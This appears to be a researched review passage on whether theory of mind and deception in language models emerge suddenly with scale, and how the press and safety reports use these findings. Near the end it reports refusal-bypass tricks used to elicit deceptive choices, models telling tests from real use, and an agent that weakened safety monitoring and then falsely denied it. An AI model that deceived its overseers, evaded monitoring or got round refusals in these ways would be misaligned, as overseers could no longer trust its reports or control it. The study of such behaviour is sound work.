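In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) applied this idea to language models. If a small model lacks an ability, it should do equally badly however researchers test it. If it has the ability but task demands lower its score, it should do better on a less demanding test, and its score should rise more than a larger model's would.

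### Four abilities, each tested in two ways

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Five were Pythia models, three were Llama 2, two each were OLMo and Gemma, and one was Mistral. Every model took two versions of four tests:

| Ability | More demanding version | Less demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy (the Digit Matrices) | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers |
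| Reflective reasoning (puzzles with a tempting wrong answer) | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Probability of the word after a prompt that asks which word comes next | Probability of the word straight after the passage |
| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is more grammatical | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

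A test can be less demanding without testing an easier problem. In arithmetic, larger numbers make the problem itself harder, while putting the same sum in a story adds demands unrelated to arithmetic.

For analogy, word prediction and grammar, the gap between the two versions of the test was significantly smaller in larger models. For reflective reasoning, the trend was similar but not significant. On the reflective reasoning puzzles, the larger models strongly preferred the tempting wrong answer. The smaller models slightly preferred the right answer to the tempting one, but when they wrote their own answers, they mostly gave neither.

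Pythia was an exception on the analogy and reasoning tests, where its gap hardly changed with size. The gap on grammar was also fairly flat for both Pythia and OLMo, whose models did little better than chance at every size when a prompt asked for a judgement. Hu and Frank suspect that Pythia differs because it trained on far less text.

They also tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on analogy and word prediction, using ten copies saved at different points in its training. Progress appeared earlier on the less demanding versions of the tests. Two researchers could therefore disagree about when the same model acquired an ability if one used a more demanding test than the other.

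Guessing may explain part of the result for analogy. A model that can't solve the matrices still picks the right answer from eight options 12.5% of the time, but it almost never writes the right digits. Hu and Frank measured the gap between the two formats as a difference in the log odds of a right answer. If a weak model guesses among the options and gets 1% of its written answers right, its gap is about 2.6. A strong model that gets 80% right from the options and 60% right in writing has a gap of about 1. So a weak model can show a larger gap without having any hidden ability.

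The reflective puzzles have the same weakness. The grammar and word prediction tests avoid it, so they are better evidence. A guesser scores 50% on both versions of the grammar test, and word prediction compares the probability of the same word each time. The grammar result is only just significant, though (p = 0.046).

### How task demands can produce an apparent leap

A test score depends on the ability and on everything else the test requires. Suppose a model has the ability to solve a given puzzle with probability a. It must also understand the question, keep track of the numbers and write the answer in the right form, and it manages each of these with probability q. If all four are independent,

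score = a × q³.

In this invented example, a and q both rise fairly steadily as models grow:

| Ability (a) | Coping with each demand (q) | Score on the demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 4% |
| 70% | 60% | 15% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 95% | 77% |

A test without the extra demands would give scores of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, a steady increase that wouldn't be described as emergence. On the demanding test, the smallest model appears to have almost none of the ability.

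The math is similar to that of all-or-nothing scoring, but the remedy is different. Schaeffer's team smoothed GPT-3's arithmetic curve by rescoring the same answers. Rescoring helps little when a model misunderstood the question, because no part of its answer may be right. Researchers have to ask the question differently. Practice questions moved the MMLU threshold to much smaller models, probably by removing a demand of this kind.

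Hu and Frank conclude that the model size at which an ability appears depends on the test and on how well a model copes with the test's demands. They do not show that this explains any particular published jump in ability.

### A memory test that smaller models misread

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (Xiaoyang Hu and Lewis, 2024) describes a case in which the misunderstanding is visible. (Frank's co-author is a different Hu, Jennifer.) The paper uses the n-back task, a common test of working memory in which letters appear one at a time and the test-taker says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. An earlier study had found that GPT-3.5 did badly when n was 2 or 3, and concluded that its working memory had limits similar to a person's.

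Hu and Lewis had each model name the letter it was using for comparison, which revealed what task the model was actually doing. All eight models were perfect when n was 1. When n was 2, the share of correctly named letters was:

| Models | Parameters | Correct letter, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (two sizes), Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | 8 to 32 billion | 9–15% |
| GPT-3.5 | unpublished | 51% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 57% |
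| Qwen 2 | 72 billion | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 99% |

The weakest model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, almost always compared each letter with the one immediately before it, as in the 1-back task, even though it had received instructions and a full demonstration of the 2-back task. When the researchers gave it short practice sequences and corrected its answers, it still never got two in a row right in ten attempts. Hu and Lewis point out that we would conclude that a person who made such consistent errors had misunderstood the task. If we looked only at the scores, working memory would seem to appear somewhere around 30 billion parameters.

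The model's probabilities are slightly more informative than its answers. The demonstration raised the probability of the correct 2-back answers relative to the 1-back answers, but the 1-back answers remained more likely. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model started with the right task and drifted towards the 1-back task as its errors accumulated. Llama, the best model, named the right letter 57% of the time when it had to go back ten places, and demonstrations of all the easier versions raised this to 72%.

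Understanding an instruction and sticking to it are abilities too, so the smaller models do lack something, but their low scores don't show that what they lack is memory. ChatGPT's very low scores on the second-order burglar stories may have a similar explanation.

### False-belief stories scored by probability

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave GPT-3 a false-belief test with few extra demands. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and Anna moves it to a basket. The text then breaks off after "Sean thinks the book is in the". The researchers read off the probabilities of the two possible endings and computed

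log odds = log p(start location) − log p(end location).

The result should be positive if Sean missed the move and negative if he watched it. Each of the 12 stories had 16 versions, and half of the 192 versions were true-belief controls. The versions also varied the order in which the story mentioned the two places, and half ended with "goes to get the book from the" instead of "thinks".

On Trott's stories, the davinci-002 version of GPT-3 gave the right place the higher probability 74.5% of the time. In Kosinski's study, the same model solved only 5% of the tasks. These figures give very different impressions of the model, but they are compatible. Guessing would be right about half the time on Trott's stories, while it would almost never solve one of Kosinski's tasks, which requires getting all 16 prompts right.

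People scored 82.7% after the researchers excluded nearly half of them, mostly for wrong answers to check questions about where the object was. Among everyone who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, about the same as GPT-3's. The researchers think the higher figure better represents attentive people. That is reasonable, because most of the wrong answers to the check questions named neither place.

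The comparison across model sizes used the words the models generated instead of the log odds. The smallest GPT-3 models, starting at about 350 million parameters, did no better than chance. The largest base model scored 60.4%, and davinci-002, which is the same size but had further training, scored 73.4%.

Scoring answers as right or wrong brings back a threshold, so a general lean towards one location can hide progress, as position bias can in the burglar stories. Suppose a model leans towards the start location by b whatever the character saw, and what the character saw shifts it by s. Its log odds of choosing the start location are then b + s in a false-belief story and b − s in a true-belief control. When b is larger than s, the model gets every false-belief story right and every control wrong. Subtracting the control's log odds from the false-belief story's gives 2s, which removes the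 bias.

In their later study of 41 open models, Trott and colleagues found such a shift, in the right direction, in 14. Average accuracy was only 56.4%. Seven additional models, most with 70 billion parameters or more, all showed the shift, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%, and none beat the best 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 74.5%. Accuracy therefore rises with size on average, but it varies so much between models that the study gives no single size at which they start to perform above chance. None of the models performed as well as people.

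### When the controls get worse

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* reports results on the same 192 stories for four sizes of OLMo 2, which come close to a matched series. The scores are from the end of each model's main stage of training, and the averages in the last row are calculated here:

| Story and last line | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
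| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

The first row has the fall and steep rise that Wei emphasises, but the controls explain much of it. When the last line was "goes to get", the 7-billion-parameter model favoured the object's real location so strongly that it got every control right but only 2 of 48 false-belief stories. The larger models leaned the other way after "thinks", and predicted a false belief even for a character who watched the move. The false-belief stories alone would suggest that an ability emerged between 7 and 13 billion parameters, but accuracy over all the stories rises by 5 to 9 points with each increase in model size.

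The average does not settle whether progress is smooth. It still climbs from 52% to 72% between 7 and 13 billion parameters on the "goes to get" stories alone. Trott and colleagues also tested finished versions of these models and found that the 13-billion-parameter one did better than the 32-billion-parameter one. These size comparisons mostly rely on accuracy, but a plot of 2s against model size would be a better test of smooth progress.

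*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* reports how models performed on the same stories at different points in training. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters rose above chance only late in the main stage of training, and the 1-billion-parameter model never clearly did. Pythia models stayed at chance, even at 12 billion parameters. They had trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 to 5 trillion for OLMo 2, so size does not seem to be sufficient without enough training text.

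Late in its training, the 13-billion-parameter model changed abruptly in both accuracy and log odds, which are a continuous metric. The change resembles sudden emergence, though over training time instead of model size, but an increase in b, the general lean towards the start location, could also explain it. The model's scores on false-belief stories with "goes to get" rose just as its scores on controls with "thinks" fell, and a higher b would cause both changes without any gain in sensitivity to what the character saw.

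### The starting size depends on the test

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* that belief attribution appears "sharply" between 3 and 7 billion parameters. In their stories, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The model must complete "Carol thinks the cup is". Three models with 3 billion parameters failed, and three with 7 billion succeeded.

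Qwen 2.5 is the only family tested at both sizes, and its smaller model was right 87% of the time. Steele and colleagues count this as a failure because accuracy differed by 28 points depending on who painted last. If the two orders were about equally common, the model was right roughly 73% of the time even in the harder order, where guessing between the two colours would be right 50% of the time. The ability was probably present at 3 billion parameters, but it seems to have been unreliable. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors, though this test has no human scores for comparison.

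Much smaller models can report a belief that the text attributes to someone. *Mechanist* (2026), which presents an AI system for studying how models work, gives accuracies based on the models' probabilities. Qwen 2.5 scored 84% with 0.5 billion parameters and 99.8% with 1.5 billion. Pythia scored 46% with 410 million, 83% with 1 billion and 79% with 2.8 billion, yet on the stories about moved objects it is still at chance with 12 billion. These results don't conflict, because reporting an attributed belief may take little more than finding the right words in the text. But a claim about the size at which an ability appears means little unless it names the test.

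*BabyReasoningBench* (2026) tests an even smaller scale, using two GPT-2 models trained on 10 million and 100 million words. Trott and colleagues estimate that a child encounters between 30 and 110 million words by the age of ten. Both models scored above the floor on explicit false-belief questions, and their overall results differed only modestly. But their success varied with the question format, so it is weak evidence of a general ability.

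### What a preference for the right answer can show

A model may prefer the right answer because of word statistics. Jennifer Hu, Sosa and Ullman give an example in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model could predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Trott's design guards against this because the same places appear in the true-belief controls, so a general association would affect both versions equally.

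The effect of "thinks" is harder to remove. People tend to say that someone "thinks" something when it may be false, and "knows" it when it is true, so a model can learn to associate "thinks" with mistakes. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people, and its size was near the middle of the range for models. *Traces of Social Competence* tested the cause more directly in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The researchers computed the difference between the model's internal activity on "thinks" and "goes to get" prompts, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's activity on other stories. Adding it during "goes to get" stories made the model more likely to attribute a false belief to the character, whether or not the character had one.

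A further reason for caution is that OLMo 2 made mistakes on other questions that a model should not make if it tracked who saw what. *Developmental Trajectories* reports that the 13-billion-parameter model usually gave the object's correct location at the start and end of a story. But when asked where the person who moved the object "thinks" it is, the model leaned towards the old location, although that person had just moved it. The model also tended to name the wrong person when asked who had put the object in its first location.

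A small preference may also have little effect on what a model writes. Shkolnikov shows that random sampling can lead a model to give a false answer even when it assigns the true one a higher probability. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) objects to tests that compare the probabilities of paired sentences, partly because there are no comparable data from young children. Researchers who study child language usually count what children produce. By one standard criterion, a child has acquired a grammatical form after using it correctly in at least 90% of the places that require it. Under that criterion, many abilities would appear later than they do when probabilities are compared, in both models and children.

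Even a reliable preference doesn't show how the model arrived at it. Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish between matching people's answers and computing them in the same way. They imagine a robot whose only rule is to raise its arm when it sees a red dot. If it faced a mirror with a red dot on its forehead, it would pass a well-known test of self-recognition without recognising itself. They prefer tests of the computation, but warn that harder tests add their own task demands. For example, people also do worse when the container in a false-belief story is transparent, though not as badly as the models did.

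Steele and colleagues looked for the computation inside models with 7 billion or more parameters. When they copied a small part of a model's internal state from a story where a character believed the colour was red into one where the character believed it was blue, the model's answer changed to red. Changing a different part switched the model's answer between what the character believed and what was true. These results are better evidence of an organised mechanism than any score, but they don't show that people use the same mechanism.

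### No equivalent test of deception

No published study appears to have given Hagendorff's burglar stories to a matched series of models and scored the answers with a continuous metric. Suitable methods exist, such as Shkolnikov's, which computes the probability of each complete answer, including the point where it ends, to compare answers of different lengths. However, he did not test a range of model sizes.

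The studies that do compare sizes used other tasks. Wu and colleagues used logic problems, on which larger open models tended to have lower deception scores, but this trend accounts for only about a third of the variation. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) used games in which a model's message could contradict its move, and it included the Gemma 3 family, whose members differ mainly in size. The stronger models more consistently avoided such contradictions when the opponent had already moved, and size did not fully explain the difference. Neither study shows whether the preference for misleading a burglar grows gradually with size or appears suddenly.

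## How do later papers, the press and safety arguments use these claims?

None of the three psychological studies shows that an ability appeared suddenly, but people who repeat the findings often imply that it did. News reports gave a date for when theory of mind appeared and treated Hagendorff's main figure as something like a rate of lying. Later research papers mostly cite the studies for the simpler claim that models can pass the tests.

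### From "spontaneously" to "breakthrough"

The press covered Kosinski's first preprint in the month he posted it. According to Discover Magazine's *AI Chatbot Spontaneously Develops A Theory of Mind* (2023), theory of mind seemed to be absent from language models until 2022, when it "spontaneously emerged". Kosinski had used "spontaneously" to mean that nobody intended the ability, but with a date attached the word suggests a sudden event.

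The date came from Kosinski's abstract. The magazine left out the 2020 model that had already solved some of the tasks, and went straight from GPT-1, which solved none, to two models from 2022 that it placed at the level of seven-year-olds and nine-year-olds. Skipping the models in between makes progress look steeper, just as plotting too few model sizes does on a graph. Below the headline, the article did include Kosinski's description of a "clear progression" and his alternative explanation that the models exploit unknown patterns in language.

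By January 2025 the study had appeared in PNAS under its neutral title, and Dolan's account for the news site PsyPost was more careful. He explained the all-or-nothing scoring and called the gains among the GPT-3 models gradual, but he still described GPT-4's result as "the breakthrough" and a leap forward. He said the strict scoring protects against guessing, which is true, but did not consider that it might also have enlarged the leap.

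Kosinski told Dolan that the capabilities of successive models "appear to grow exponentially". The scoring may also have contributed to that impression. In the same interview, he called theory of mind one of many emergent abilities and said that human abilities "do not emerge out of nowhere", because the brain finds patterns in its training data. If that also holds for language models, an emergent ability has a source in the training text, and "emergent" does not imply a jump in ability.

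### What happened to the figure of 99.16%

Hagendorff reported in his PNAS abstract that GPT-4 behaves deceptively in simple test scenarios 99.16% of the time. This is the average for the two first-order burglar tasks, in which the prompt supplied the goal. GPT-4 nearly always solved these puzzles, but the figure doesn't measure how often it lies to users. The abstract doesn't mention the burglar, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily misunderstand the figure.

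In June 2024, Futurism quoted the figure in an article about the ability of language models to lie to human observers "on purpose". The Washington Times (2024) took the story from Futurism, rounded the number to 99.2%, and wrote of models deceiving human observers "intentionally". The experiment had no human observers. Futurism included Hagendorff's warning that models lack intentions in the human sense, but The Washington Times omitted it. Both outlets also paired the study with research on Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy, which did mislead human opponents. This pairing makes the 99% look even more like a rate of deceiving people.

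Both articles also mentioned "Machiavellianism", a manipulative attitude that psychologists measure in people. In this part of the study, Hagendorff used the stories in which an ordinary visitor, not a burglar, asks about the expensive object. Before the story, he told the model that its wealth was at stake and that other people were its rivals. He then asked it to describe how it would manoeuvre to get its way, even unethically, and used two tricks to bypass refusals. The share of deceptive choices rose in every case:

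| | Without the added text | With the added text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending a room | 9% | 53% |
| ChatGPT, labelling a box | 36% | 49% |
| GPT-4, recommending a room | 0.4% | 60% |
| GPT-4, labelling a box | 23% | 91% |

These results show how strongly a prompt can influence a model's choices. Futurism wrote that models "can be encouraged" towards Machiavellianism, which is close to what Hagendorff did. The Washington Times wrote that models "can exhibit" it, leaving out the encouragement.

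In Marketplace's *AI is learning how to lie* (August 2024), Hagendorff described the burglar story himself. He said the findings did not trouble him, because the models in his research had not deceived any human users. He also said the models had deceived "autonomously, more or less", since he gave them a goal and left the method to them. He did give them a goal, but the deceptive method was one of the two options they were given.

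### What papers from 2026 take from the studies

*Evolving Deception* (2026), a study of how competition makes AI agents more deceptive over rounds of self-improvement, cites Hagendorff only for the point that language models can manage first-order deception. His results support that point well, and it would be just as useful if the ability had grown slowly. The same paper describes bluffing by poker programs as an "emergent strategy". Here "emergent" means that the strategy develops because it wins, whatever the size of the program.

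Shkolnikov expects the ability that Hagendorff measured to grow as developers train larger models on more text containing examples of deceit. That expectation doesn't depend on the ability having appeared suddenly.

The review *Understanding Large Language Models* cites Kosinski only as evidence that an ability exists, and Hagendorff as evidence of a leap as well. It discusses both under the heading of emergent capabilities, meaning complex behaviour that arises from a fairly simple architecture and training rule. It adds that researchers cannot predict such behaviour from the training objective, data and architecture. The 2022 definition uses a different kind of unpredictability, since researchers might still forecast an ability's growth by testing smaller models even if nobody could have derived the ability from a model's design.

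*From Hallucination to Scheming* includes "emergent misalignment" in its list of risks, using "emergent" in another sense. The term refers to cases where further training on a narrow, seemingly harmless task makes a model deceptive much more broadly. In one result the survey cites, making just 1% of the data misaligned reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. The effect is unintended, but it comes from a change in training and does not imply that a model must reach a certain size.

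The claim of unpredictability matters most in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a report for policymakers to which more than 100 experts contributed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. They think this makes planning difficult, because nobody knows when a model will suddenly gain a strategically important ability. They cite machine-learning research on the sudden jumps, including the papers by Wei and colleagues and by Du and colleagues, but no psychological tests. They add, citing Schaeffer and colleagues, that researchers disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

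Their example is adding large numbers, which models got sharply better at once people prompted them to work step by step. The new prompt caused that jump, so it does not show what happens when developers make a model larger.

### When does a smooth curve give warning?

In the preprint of their 2023 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues explained why emergence worries safety researchers. If abilities can appear abruptly, larger models might one day acquire dangerous ones "without warning". A developer that tests its smaller models would find nothing, and would discover the danger only after training the larger one. If the ability grows smoothly under a suitable metric, the developer can detect the trend in smaller models and has time to prepare safeguards.

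Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful task has ten steps, and that a model must get all of them right. If errors on different steps are independent, five successive models might perform like this:

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing the task | Expected successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0.3 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1.4 |
| 80% | 11% | 5.4 |
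| 90% | 35% | 17 |

The metric argument has practical value for safety because it affects whether evaluators can forecast what later models will do. An evaluator who counts completed tasks will probably see no successes from either of the first two models. Scoring each step will show a steady rise from the start, which the evaluator could use to forecast the later models' performance.

The harm, however, depends mostly on the middle column, because an attack that fails at one step may fail altogether. The sudden rise in completed tasks is then a real rise in danger, even though an all-or-nothing metric produces it, and a better metric would only make that rise easier to predict.

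Smooth progress doesn't guarantee enough notice either. If the developer goes straight from the third model to the fifth, the success rate climbs from about 3% to 35% in a single release. Also, smooth progress gives warning only if evaluators knew in advance which steps to score. But researchers can get good warning of a sharp rise if they have a way to forecast it, as they did for mathematics problems by giving small models hints.

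Telling an existing model to reason step by step can be enough to improve its performance, as it was with the burglar stories. A test before release can therefore miss abilities that users later draw out of the same model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish between tests and real use. A dangerous ability could therefore stay hidden from evaluators, even if it had grown gradually.

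### Would general intelligence be foreseeable?

The metric argument has also led to an overstatement in the opposite direction. In March 2023, an open letter with more than 1,000 signatories called for a six-month pause in large AI experiments, partly because of models' unpredictable "emergent capabilities". That May, in Stanford HAI's article on the metric argument, Katharine Miller wrote that we need not worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work. The passage appeared under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

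Some of the confidence came from Schaeffer, who told Miller that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming." His paper does not establish this. It rescored existing results, and its argument applies to one task and one family of models at a time. AGI would involve many tasks, and it has no agreed metric that rises smoothly. Developers may also change their training methods, which would break the trend within a family. The article leaves out the paper's statement that language models may still have emergent abilities.

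The same three researchers later studied why benchmark scores remain so hard to predict. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will appear. They added that even perfect forecasts of benchmark scores would leave real-world effects uncertain.

The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* reported the same preprint more accurately. It said only that the work "could be good news" for safety research, and kept the researchers' caveat. It also noted that they had not tested in-context learning, which might be a genuine case of emergence.

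### Which part of Hagendorff's argument needs suddenness?

Hagendorff connects his results to a scenario that safety researchers fear, in which a model develops a hidden aim during training and deceives its supervisors to protect that aim. He calls the development of such aims "purely theoretical". But a model would first have to understand how deception works, and he argues that his experiments show that this "prestage" is complete.

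This argument requires only that the ability exists, so it would be equally strong if models had improved by the same amount every year since GPT-2. Its weak points are that the burglar stories are narrow and that they supply the goal, so they provide no evidence that a model will form a hidden aim of its own. *From Hallucination to Scheming* lists three requirements for strategic deception: theory of mind, awareness of one's situation and goal-directed behaviour. Meeting one requirement removes an obstacle but doesn't show how likely a model is to meet the others.

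Hagendorff's forecast assumes that the later stages can be predicted, so it does not depend on abilities emerging suddenly. In 2023 he expected future models to handle more complex deception because he saw the ability growing. A year later he told Marketplace that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were starting to cope well with the complex stories that GPT-4 had struggled with. Someone could have extrapolated that trend, at least roughly.

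He also warned that people can instruct chatbots to deceive others. This risk exists with any model that can follow such an instruction, even without a hidden aim or a sudden change in ability.

Evidence about deception by working agents now comes from tests on professional tasks, such as those by Xu and colleagues, and from developers' reports of incidents. In October 2026, according to ABC News, OpenAI described an agent that took a routine instruction as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. The incident is closer to the feared scenario than any burglar story because the agent made a false statement about its own conduct and the monitoring meant to control it.

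A false denial doesn't by itself show why a model made it. Shkolnikov imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. It would trade and conceal the trade a quarter of the time, with no aim of misleading anyone. He proposes checking whether a model makes false denials that protect its gains more often than false confessions that bring it nothing, which a single incident can't show.
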